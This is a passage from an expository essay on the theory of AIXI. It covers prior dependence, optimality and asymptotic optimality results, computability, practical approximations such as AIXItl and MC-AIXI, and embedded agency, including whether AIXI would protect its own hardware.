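The same construction works for other policies. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly, and a policy might get only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing gets 1/2. A gambler with such a prior could stay forever with any slot machine that pays something. A set of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which every mistake is recoverable, is one exception if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes.

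The dogmatic machine can be similar to the ordinary one. For ε = 0.01, it can run any program written for the ordinary machine if about 7 bits are added to the program. Seven bits add about 2.4 to the main term of Solomonoff's bound, so the change would hardly affect a predictor, but an agent might never act again. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no general invariance theorem for AIXI.

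The result shows that "use a universal prior" is not enough to determine how the agent behaves, and that evidence will not always make up for a bad choice of prior. It does not show that AIXI would do nothing on a reference machine that people would actually choose. The priors were chosen to cause problems, and a computer scientist would be unlikely to pick a machine with a built-in penalty for moving.

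### Which agent has the highest score?

Legg-Hutter intelligence uses the same kind of weights, so it also depends on the machine. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) showed that almost the entire score can come from a single environment. For any environment, such as noughts and crosses against a particular opponent, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. On this machine, programs that begin with one to ten 0s and then a 1 never halt. Given eleven 0s followed by a program p, the machine runs p in the ordinary way.

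The game now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 1/1,000, so an agent's intelligence is half its reward at noughts and crosses, plus less than 0.001 for everything else. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs some restriction on the reference machine.

He also pointed out that the chosen environment could be biased against AIXI. A finite table can list what AIXI, defined on some other machine, would do in its first n steps, and the environment can give no reward for those actions. If those steps count for most of the total reward, another agent will score higher than AIXI.

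Leike and Hutter made the gap almost as large as possible. Suppose AIXI's first action on an ordinary machine is A. We can define an environment that gives zero reward forever if the first action is A, and maximum reward forever otherwise. A new prior gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary prior a weight of 0.001. Under this new prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

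This doesn't contradict the proof that AIXI has the highest score. Each reference machine defines its own version of AIXI and its own intelligence measure, and each AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only on the measure defined by the same machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary measure. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some measure. Hutter's balanced Pareto optimality has the same weakness, because it relies on the same weights.

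Pareto optimality uses no weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. For example, an agent that always accepts free money does better in many environments than one that always refuses it. But the accepting agent would have to do at least as well in every environment to show that the refusing agent is not Pareto optimal, and it does not. There is a history after which the two agents act differently for the first time. Some environment reproduces that history exactly, then pays the maximum forever to an agent that refuses and nothing to one that accepts, so the accepting agent does worse there. This environment is computable even if the agents' policies are not, because it needs to store only a finite history and one action.

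The same argument applies to any policy and any rival. After reviewing the known standards of optimality, Leike and Hutter write that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". They allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only as a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal Turing machine.

### Could one machine be the natural choice?

Most people would call the machine with a million coin tosses built in less natural than the ordinary one. If we could make that judgement precise, we could exclude the machines that cause trouble.

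One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This would exclude another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the *indifference prior*. Suppose an agent lives for 100 steps and chooses 0 or 1 at each. On their machine, every program begins with a 100-bit key, and each 1 in the key flips the corresponding action before it reaches the environment. All keys are equally likely, so every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of rewards, and every policy is optimal. No program on this machine is shorter than 100 bits, which is a reason to call it unnatural.

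Dogmatic priors are harder to exclude in this way. The interpreter for the dogmatic machine has to describe the favoured policy, so it is long if the policy is complicated, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The proposal also requires choosing a standard machine, and Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the arbitrary choice.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. After a universal machine reads the first bit of its input, we can treat it as a new machine whose input is the remaining bits. The coin-toss machine, for example, turns into the ordinary machine once it has read a 1. Random input thus produces a random walk from one machine to another. The ordinary machine turns into the coin-toss machine only if the random bits describe s, which is extremely unlikely. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, unnatural machines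 would have small shares. We could then use the shares as weights to average over all the machines.

Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an infinite sequence of machines in which the walk moves from the ith machine to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The probability of following the sequence forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, or about 0.29. Such a walk never returns to its starting point, so it never settles into fixed shares.

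Some smaller sets of machines do produce stable shares, but someone has to choose the set, and relabelling the machines' outputs turns any set that works into another that works equally well. Müller thinks every other method will face the same difficulty. For example, to measure the complexity of a box of gas, we have to write the state of its particles as a string. We could list the positions first or the velocities first, and the two strings may have different complexities. Müller proved his result only for his own method. His relabelling argument against all other methods is not a proof, but it is strong, because any purely mathematical method would need a reason to prefer one labelling to another.

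Giving every environment the same weight would not avoid the problem. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state. For every such environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives 0. If environments of the same size have equal weight, these differences cancel out and every agent gets the same score, which is 0.5 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1. Under these weights, an agent learns nothing useful from experience, because the past carries no information about the future. So a measure has to favour some environments over others to rank agents at all.

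Hibbard suggested using what we know about the world to choose the environments. He would write them in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and set a minimum and maximum program length so that no small group of environments could dominate the score. Short programs in such a language often respond to similar actions in similar ways, as physical objects do. This could be a good way to test machines that have to work in our world. But which agent counts as most intelligent would then depend on an assumption about that world, and other languages would still give somewhat different rankings.

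Michael Timothy Bennett has proposed a theory without a reference machine. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he argues that the problem comes from treating an agent as software, whose behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it. He instead models the agent as part of its environment and claims to derive an objective upper bound on intelligent behaviour. His ideal learner ignores program length and chooses the "weakest" hypothesis that fits its experience, which is roughly the one that leaves the most possibilities open. His proof that no other rule for choosing hypotheses is better overall assumes that all tasks are equally likely and are stated in a finite vocabulary. These assumptions replace the prior, so someone who thinks some tasks are likelier than others, or who would describe them in a different vocabulary, has no reason to accept the bound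 as objective.

### Doing well eventually

We could ask which agents eventually do well in every environment, rather than which agent does best under a particular prior. This standard does not mention a reference machine. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of it. Both compare the agent's expected future reward at each step with that of an agent that knows the environment and takes over from the same position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap averaged over its lifetime shrinks to zero in every computable environment, which allows it to keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

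Hutter's heaven and hell example showed that no agent can do as well in every environment as an informed agent that acts from the start. The example doesn't rule out asymptotic optimality, because an informed agent that took over in hell couldn't do any better than the agent already there.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and his proof applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. So even an AIXI with a sensible reference machine can settle for less reward than it could get in some environments.

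#### Agents that keep exploring

Agents that explore more than AIXI can do better by this standard. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. An agent with the dogmatic prior from the table would pick something other than the penalising environment about once in 100 draws. It would then sometimes leave the favoured policy and find out whether the penalty was real. Leike and others proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal.

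Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, given any computable way of discounting future rewards. In one environment, the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. In another environment, a long enough run of "down" makes that action pay 1 from then on. The agent never completes such a run, so it can't tell the two environments apart. It keeps earning at most 1/2, although an informed agent could expect at least 3/4.

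Eight years later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, got around this result with Inq, an agent that acts partly at random. Random exploration can become rarer without ever stopping. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore about 14 times in its first million steps. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and because it has only a finite amount to learn about which environment it is in, its exploration fades away. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it does not become more and more farsighted. The proof works for any prior that gives the true environment a positive weight and contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so the result does not depend on the reference machine.

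#### The cost of trying everything

Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent would count as optimal by this standard even if it deliberately entered a state of permanent misery, because no policy could then earn more reward.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) assumes that the true environment offers no way of earning close to the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent can then never rule out that some untested course of action leads to something better, so it must keep trying everything. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any event the agent could bring about either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance of success.

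If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. For the known asymptotically optimal agents, the result holds even without the assumption about rewards.

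Mentee is a more cautious agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But this guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, so Mentee does not define a limit of intelligence by itself.

Asymptotic optimality also fails to single out one agent. An agent that acted at random for a trillion steps and then behaved like Inq would still be strongly asymptotically optimal. To prefer Inq to this agent, we have to compare how well they do before the limit. That depends on which environments they are likely to meet, so we need a prior again.

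### Does missing probability mean death?

AIXI's definition involves at least one other free choice besides the reference machine. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than one, which Hutter treated as a minor defect. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that an agent's best action can depend on how we interpret the missing probability.

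On the usual interpretation, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies and receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what happens next, because the programs that have stopped printing don't indicate what will follow. The probability that the next bit is a 0 is then a range. In the earlier example, where programs that next print a 0 had 60% of the weight and programs that print nothing more had 10%, the range is 60% to 70%. Under their pessimistic rule for this case, a policy's value is its expected reward given the worst permitted way of distributing the missing probability.

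They describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops producing output before it gives the reward. The first reward counts for 1/2 its value, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3, so the safe action is better.

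If missing probability means ignorance, the agent is sure of a reward of at least 1 at every later step, because this environment has no lower reward. It also has some chance of 2, so the value of the risky policy rises to 4/3. The risky action is now better, although the environment and the rewards have not changed.

The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore acts the same under both. But if missing probability means death, adding the same amount to every reward can change which policy is best. If we subtract 1 from each reward in the example, the safe action gives 0 and the risky one gives 1. An agent that treats missing probability as death should now take the risk, because it gains nothing by staying alive on the safe action. If all rewards are negative, this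 agent does best to die as soon as possible, and work that Wyeth and Hutter cite describes such agents as suicidal. Under the pessimistic rule, adding the same amount to every reward never changes which policy is best.

The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. Under this reading, for a broad class of goals, a program can approximate a policy's value by producing estimates that rise towards it. Under the death reading, this is not generally possible when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, though they also know of no strong argument that missing probability matches a real chance of death. They suggest that a well-justified way of rescaling the probabilities, as Solomonoff did, might be better than either reading.

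## How close can a real computation come to AIXI?

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but one might still approximate it. A short program can compute π to as many digits as we ask for. AIXI's universal prior is harder to approximate, because no general method can determine how far an estimate is from the true value.

### Degrees of uncomputability

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any accuracy we choose and then stop. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it, though the program need not indicate how close any guess is.

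Whether a given program ever stops is a question of the second kind. No program can answer it correctly in every case, but a program can make guesses that always end up right. It starts with the guess "no", runs the given program, and changes its guess to "yes" if the given program stops. If the guess is still "no" after a year, we cannot tell whether it is final. Computer scientists call such a procedure an *anytime algorithm* because we can interrupt it at any time and take its current guess.

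It is harder to find out whether a program stops on *every* input. A program that has stopped on the first million inputs may still run forever on the next one, and a program that is still running may stop in a minute. No program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every program we might ask about. For that we would need a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given computation stops. Logicians arrange such problems in levels, called the *arithmetical hierarchy*, in which each level uses an oracle for the one below. An ordinary computer can approach limit computable quantities but nothing higher in the hierarchy.

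In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) worked out where these ideals belong in the hierarchy. The universal prior is the easiest to approximate. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−l(p)) to a total whenever a program p finishes printing the string. The total rises towards the right value, but we never know how far it still has to rise.

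A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it is limit computable, though its estimates can rise or fall as more programs finish. If the sequence so far is 01, the probability that the next bit is 0 is ξ(010)/ξ(01). This ratio might go from 0.06/0.10 (60%) to 0.06/0.12 (50%) and then to 0.08/0.12 (67%).

Solomonoff's method of rescaling the probabilities keeps them limit computable, but for some reference machines, deleting the programs that stop printing produces a prior that is not even limit computable.

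### Why exact AIXI is out of reach

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were computable, we could write an environment that runs its own copy of AIXI and compares the agent's actions with the copy's. The reward would be 0 as long as they match, and 1 at every step after the first mismatch.

This environment would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight, say 0.001. As AIXI learned to predict the results of its own actions, its expected reward would fall towards 0 and eventually below 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But a different action would earn the maximum in this environment, so that action's expected value would be at least 0.001. AIXI would have to choose it, which contradicts our assumption that the copy showed what AIXI would choose. Therefore no program can compute AIXI.

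A program might still approach AIXI's choices through successive guesses, but ties can keep the guesses from settling. Suppose actions A and B are both worth exactly 0.7, and the program's improving estimates put A ahead by 0.1, then B by 0.05, then A by 0.025, and so on. If the program always guesses the current leader, it will switch forever. Either action would do, but the program can't confirm that the values are equal, because a small difference might still show up later.

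The paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable and "cannot be approximated using finite computation", but its theorems prove less than that. They show that the exact policy is at most one level above limit computable, and they construct one environment in which the need to break ties prevents any anytime algorithm from converging to the best policy. For the mixture of all environments that AIXI plans with, the lower bounds are weaker. They establish that AIXI is uncomputable, but leave open whether ties prevent anytime algorithms from converging to its choices.

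### Settling for almost the best

An *ε-optimal* policy has an expected reward within ε of the best possible, where ε is any small positive number. This tolerance solves the problem of ties. In the example, the program could stick with its current action until another one looked better by at least 0.01. It would switch between A and B for the first few estimates, then stop once the lead shrank below 0.01. Leike and Hutter use a grid of rounded values for the same purpose, and prove that for every ε there is a limit computable policy within ε of AIXI's expected reward.

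| | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Uncomputable, and at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

The near-optimal agent is thus uncomputable because of uncertainty about the environment. The agent in the first row can ignore rewards so distant that discounting makes them negligible, and calculate the rest. AIXI has to wait for programs that may never print anything more. For at least one reference machine and some ε, no ε-optimal version of AIXI is computable. We therefore can't calculate how long to wait for a good answer on that machine, because if we could, we could compute the answer by waiting that long and reading it off.

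The result also depends on how we define expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) identifies a flaw in Hutter's older definition for agents with an infinite future, which counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action B gives a reward of 0.01 and no further reward in an environment that continues forever. The older definition favours B because it ignores the reward from A. On some reference machines, even the ε-optimal agents under this definition are not limit computable. The newer definition counts every reward the agent receives. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so the expected total can be approximated from below.

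Leike and Hutter point out that, for any fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a finite list of what to do after each possible history, and some program contains that list. On the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale, total reward in each environment is at most 1 and the environments' weights have a finite sum, so AIXI earns nearly all of its score within some finite number of steps. A program with a long enough list could copy AIXI for those steps and score almost as high, whatever it did afterwards. Computable agents can therefore get as close as we like to the top of the scale. But no general method can fill in the list for every lifetime, and even with only two possible observations per step, a list covering 100 steps would need more than 10³⁰ entries.

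### Should theory use an ideal that nothing approaches?

Leike and Hutter propose that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked at MIRI, holds a similar view. He doesn't much mind how long an approximation takes to converge, but if no approximation converges at all, he thinks "all bets are off". He describes his position as somewhat nonstandard.

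His reason is that theories at different levels of computability can give very different impressions of what is possible. With a powerful enough oracle, we might find an agent that solves some problem perfectly, even though no sequence of real computations approaches it. There might also be an endless series of approximable agents, each better than the last, but no approximable agent better than all of them. A theory that allowed stronger oracles would then include a single best agent that real computers could not approximate.

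This test is useful for rejecting ideals, but passing it does little to recommend one, since a procedure whose guesses settle after 10¹⁰⁰ years is still an anytime algorithm. Demski regards practical usefulness as the real target, and polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) as a closer substitute for it than approximability. He focuses on approximability because anything stricter seems to him to give up a lot, while anything looser is hard to connect with reality.

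### AIXItl

Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI called AIXI*tl*. Before each action, it runs every program up to *l* bits long for up to *t* steps. Each program outputs a proposed action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could win this contest by overestimating its own reward. To prevent this, before it starts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate. Measured by these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits.

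Each action takes about t · 2^l steps of computation, so adding one bit to l doubles the work. When l = 100, the longest programs are only the size of a dozen letters of ordinary text, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. A computer that could run 10¹⁸ programs per second would need around 40,000 years to choose one action.

*From AGI to ASI* makes the same point about brute-force approximations of AIXI in general. They are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but need "very rapidly growing compute resources to achieve linear improvements in intelligence". The paper does not quantify this growth, but AIXItl gives some idea of it if we use program length as a rough stand-in for ability. According to the paper, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade. Four times as much computation would let AIXItl consider programs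 2 bits longer.

Demski objects that AIXItl forces an uncomputable object into a computable form. He contrasts it with logical induction, which also requires an enormous amount of computation, but whose designers had to solve new problems about how to reason with limited time. AIXItl just limits the size of an exhaustive search. It shows that a computable agent can satisfy a version of Hutter's standard, but it is little help to someone who can test only a thousand programs.

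### A version that ran on real computers

In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and others published MC-AIXI, an approximation that ran on ordinary hardware. It replaced the two parts of AIXI that need the most computation.

MC-AIXI predicts with *context trees* instead of considering every program. A context tree gives a probability for the next bit based on the last few bits, such as "after 01, expect a 1 with probability 0.9". Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all such trees up to a fixed depth without listing them, and gives more weight to the smaller ones. To plan, MC-AIXI uses Monte Carlo search (the "MC" in its name), which simulates a random sample of possible futures instead of all of them and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far.

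The same program learned several small games, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. Nobody gave it the rules, so it had to learn from its observations and rewards. This was good evidence that a general design based on AIXI could learn different tasks without being rewritten for each one.

MC-AIXI was practical because it gave up most of AIXI's hypotheses. A context tree of fixed depth can't represent a rule that depends on much earlier events. Shane Legg has noted that context tree weighting can learn some complex sequences but not others. With more computing power and the same trees, MC-AIXI would plan better, but it would approach the best agent for a much narrower set of environments than AIXI's.

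### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program able to predict almost anything cannot be as short as AIXI's formula, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He counts a program as able to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

For any computable predictor, we can write a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and prints the opposite of the bit it predicts next. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a complexity of n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can print whichever bit the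 predictor gives the lower probability.

Some predictors reach this limit. Legg describes one that stores the number h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, then follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. After enough predictions, only the programs that print forever can print enough bits, so it chooses among those. Its instructions are short, and nearly all of its complexity is in h. Reaching the limit therefore depends on knowing h rather than on a cleverer learning rule, and no algorithm can compute h for every n.

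Legg also proved that we cannot identify very powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose a program searches systematically through all proofs for one showing that some particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. If it finds one, the program is a short description of that predictor, since it needs only the rules of proof and the number n. But a predictor this powerful has to be complex, so for large n no such proof exists. Legg estimates that this limit lies around n = 1,000 bits. He concludes that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly an experimental activity, and that the same applies to agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict the results of their actions.

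These theorems would rule out a simple theory of finite intelligence if the sequences that defeat simple predictors mattered in practice. Another result in the same paper suggests they may not. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, for all sufficiently large n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Before predicting the next bit, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that fits the bits seen so far. The limit of 2^n could be replaced by any computable function that grows faster. So a sequence that defeats this predictor must take at least 2^n steps to produce its nth bit for infinitely many n, and at n = 100 that is more than 10³⁰ steps. It's hard to think of a natural process we would need to predict that takes so much computation.

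However, this simple predictor might take 10⁶⁰ steps to make its 100th prediction. If we also limit the predictor's time, Legg's first argument applies again, since printing the opposite of a prediction takes hardly longer than making it. So for every fast predictor, there is a sequence almost as quick to compute that it always gets wrong. A simple theory of prediction can cover all the sequences we are likely to meet if we ignore running time, but otherwise no predictor is best for all sequences, and a theory has to specify which sequences are worth predicting. Legg thought the way forward was probably to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and expected the analysis to be much harder.

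### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian predictor without listing any hypotheses. Suppose half of its training sequences consist only of ones and the other half come from a fair coin. Of the sequences that begin with 111, 17 out of 18 continue with another 1. A network that predicts this data as well as possible will therefore give another 1 a probability of 17/18, which is what Bayes' rule gives for these two hypotheses.

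If the training data come from random programs instead of two coins, the best possible predictor is Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and others trained networks on the output of a universal Turing machine that ran on random bits. These data could only approximate the universal prior, partly because some programs never finish. They still found that the networks could learn to predict a new sequence from its earlier symbols, and that larger networks did better.

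Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, extended the experiment to real data. He generated a string of random characters and passed it through neural networks with random settings. This adds no information to the string, but it adds structure, such as recurring characters and patterns. A monkey typing on a computer is more likely to produce Shakespeare than a monkey at a typewriter, because it only has to type a program that prints the plays, and such a program can be shorter than the plays.

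Bloem trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict these strings. Every 5,000 training examples, he tested it on six simple datasets it had not trained on. The network needed fewer bits per character on all six than the 8 needed by random guessing. He also compared it with a *Markov model*, which predicts each character by counting what followed the same few characters earlier in the text. He used whichever context length from zero to five characters worked best, and the network beat the Markov model on some of the datasets but not all. Larger networks performed better. When he went on to train the network on real data, the earlier training helped it learn faster and generalise better.

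Bloem assumes that real data come from some combination of computation and randomness. This avoids the objection, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, that all predictors perform equally well when averaged over every possible task. He shows theoretically that repeatedly passing random data through suitable recurrent networks (networks that process their input one step at a time) can approximate the universal prior in the limit, if the inputs and outputs also grow without bound.

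The experiments show that some of what a network learns from random computations carries over to text and code, but not that the network comes close to Solomonoff induction. A Markov model that uses five characters is a weak baseline, yet the network predicted worse than it on some of Bloem's artificial datasets, which he had designed to have a better solution. Nobody can measure the remaining gap exactly, because the ideal predictions are not computable.

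*From AGI to ASI* nevertheless treats this as a possible route to universal AI. On this view, a language model trained on much of the internet is a limited approximation of universal compression, and adding planning to it would follow AIXI's design. The paper calls its arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive" and concedes that AIXI's theory has not been the main influence on modern AI. It also says that extra computation rarely helps much if a program uses it for brute-force search. Most gains come from making the search more efficient, through better starting assumptions or shortcuts for judging a position.

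### Small errors in rare environments

A network that predicts well on average could still predict some environments very badly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies how much this matters once an agent acts on the predictions.

Suppose a network's training loss, averaged over whole training episodes, is η bits worse than the ideal predictor's. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits appears in about one in a million episodes. If all of the network's extra error fell in that environment, its extra error there could be around a million times η. For η = 0.001 bits, that is about 1,000, whereas the main term of Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error in such an environment is about 7. In general, the extra error can be of the order of η · 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity. Suwandi credits Li and Teng with proving this in 2026 for predictors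 that only observe.

A network's prediction errors can grow when an agent acts on its predictions. The network gets little practice at predicting the results of actions that were rare in its training data, and the agent may choose those actions much more often. If the agent's actions make a situation 100 times as common as it was in training, the possible error can also be 100 times as large. An agent that picks whatever looks best is particularly likely to end up in such situations, because it tends to choose actions whose results the network overestimates. If the training data never included an action, even a perfect training score would give no evidence of how well the network predicts that action's results.

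Suwandi proves that errors of this size occur for infinitely many computable environments, and that computable predictors can make them. This is a worst-case result, and real networks may spread their errors more evenly. Rare environments also cause less trouble if they look the same as common ones until after the agent has made its predictions, because the network has had plenty of practice with those observations.

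The paper also gives a limit on how much reward a planning agent can lose. Suppose total reward is between 0 and 1. For any policy, the difference between its true expected reward under the ideal mixture and the network's estimate is at most

δ + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2),

where δ is the probability of reaching a situation that the policy makes more than c times as common as it was in training. With η = 0.001 and c = 10, the second term is about 0.06. If the agent also has a 30% chance of entering poorly covered situations, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.36. More training on the same kind of data can reduce η, but to reduce δ, the agent has to gather different data or avoid situations that it has rarely seen.

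## What happens when the ideal reasoner is part of the world it reasons about?

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable. A world that contains AIXI, or another agent like it, will therefore usually lie outside AIXI's hypotheses. The main theorems about AIXI's performance assume that the true environment is one of those hypotheses, so they usually don't cover such a world. AIXI*tl*, the computable version, has the same problem because it takes longer to run than any program it considers.

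People and computers are *embedded agents*. They are part of the environment they reason about and consist of the same stuff.

### Two predictors play matching pennies

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and Player 2 wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

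Player 2 could run Player 1's program, see what it chooses and do the opposite. This strategy beats any program that eventually makes a choice, whether it always picks heads or follows the binary digits of π. But if Player 1 also runs Player 2's program, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever chooses.

A better method of prediction would not help, because the two players cannot both predict correctly. If Player 1 were going to choose heads, Player 2 would predict this and choose tails. But then Player 1 would predict tails and choose tails too. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a universal Turing machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while playing the game. A halting oracle would let a player predict any ordinary program, but not an opponent with the same oracle.

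Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose at random. If both choose heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy. A set of strategies with this property is called a *Nash equilibrium*. But game theory starts from a list of the players and treats them separately from everything else. Fallenstein and her colleagues object that players are physical things like rocks and clouds, and that an ideal reasoner should be able to treat them that way.

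### Outside the game and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the real world. There is no clear boundary between her and it, she is smaller than it is, and events in it can change how she thinks. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy.

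Emmy faces several problems that Alexei does not. She will take only one action, so it is unclear how to define the consequences of the others. If she builds a successor more intelligent than herself, she needs some reason to trust that it will keep her goals. If she sets up a part of herself to raise money for saving the world, that part might propose plans that raise money but destroy the world. She also has to learn about a world too large for her to model exactly, so the truth is not among her hypotheses.

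Bayesian learning can go badly wrong when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but a predictor considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time. Starting from equal weights, each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. The predictor is more than 99% sure of 75% when heads are five ahead, and just as sure of 25% when tails are five ahead. As the tosses continue, each side will get five ahead again and again, so the predictor will swing between these two false beliefs forever.

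Even if every hypothesis in its mixture is false, a Bayesian predictor is still guaranteed to do only a limited amount worse than any one of them. If a hypothesis has a starting weight of 1/1,024, the predictor needs at most 10 more bits than that hypothesis to encode the data. Solomonoff's predictor therefore has this guarantee relative to every computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's *actions* still require the true environment to be among its hypotheses.

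A bigger brain would not solve all of Emmy's problems, because her beliefs are part of the world and other agents may respond to them. She can be in the position of a mapmaker drawing the final route of an unfinished road, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build something else. Any map will be wrong, however much paper the mapmaker has.

### Could AIXI learn to protect itself?

An older dispute is about how AIXI would behave if someone with an impossibly powerful computer put it in a robot. Critics argued that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen.

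AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action at every step until the horizon, even after an anvil destroys its computer. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop printing, which is usually interpreted as death. But a program that prints normally until an anvil falls and then stops needs extra instructions, and AIXI has never died, so its experience gives it no reason to favour such a program.

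Defenders replied that Solomonoff's method can learn any computable pattern in its observations. With a mirror and enough experience, AIXI should learn to favour programs that simulate a room containing a robot, whose camera supplies AIXI's observations and whose motors carry out its actions. Such a program can predict that the robot will no longer affect anything if its motors are crushed. If AIXI must move around to earn reward, it then has a reason to avoid the anvil.

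This reply works for cameras and motors, but not for the computer that does the reasoning. Suppose a cosmic ray is about to corrupt the robot's memory and make the robot choose badly tomorrow. AIXI might learn that the memory's contents match its own calculations. But every hypothesis takes tomorrow's action as an input, and AIXI's formula sets that input to the best action. AIXI therefore expects to choose well tomorrow whatever happens to the memory, and would give up no reward to protect it. This point persuaded at least one of AIXI's defenders.

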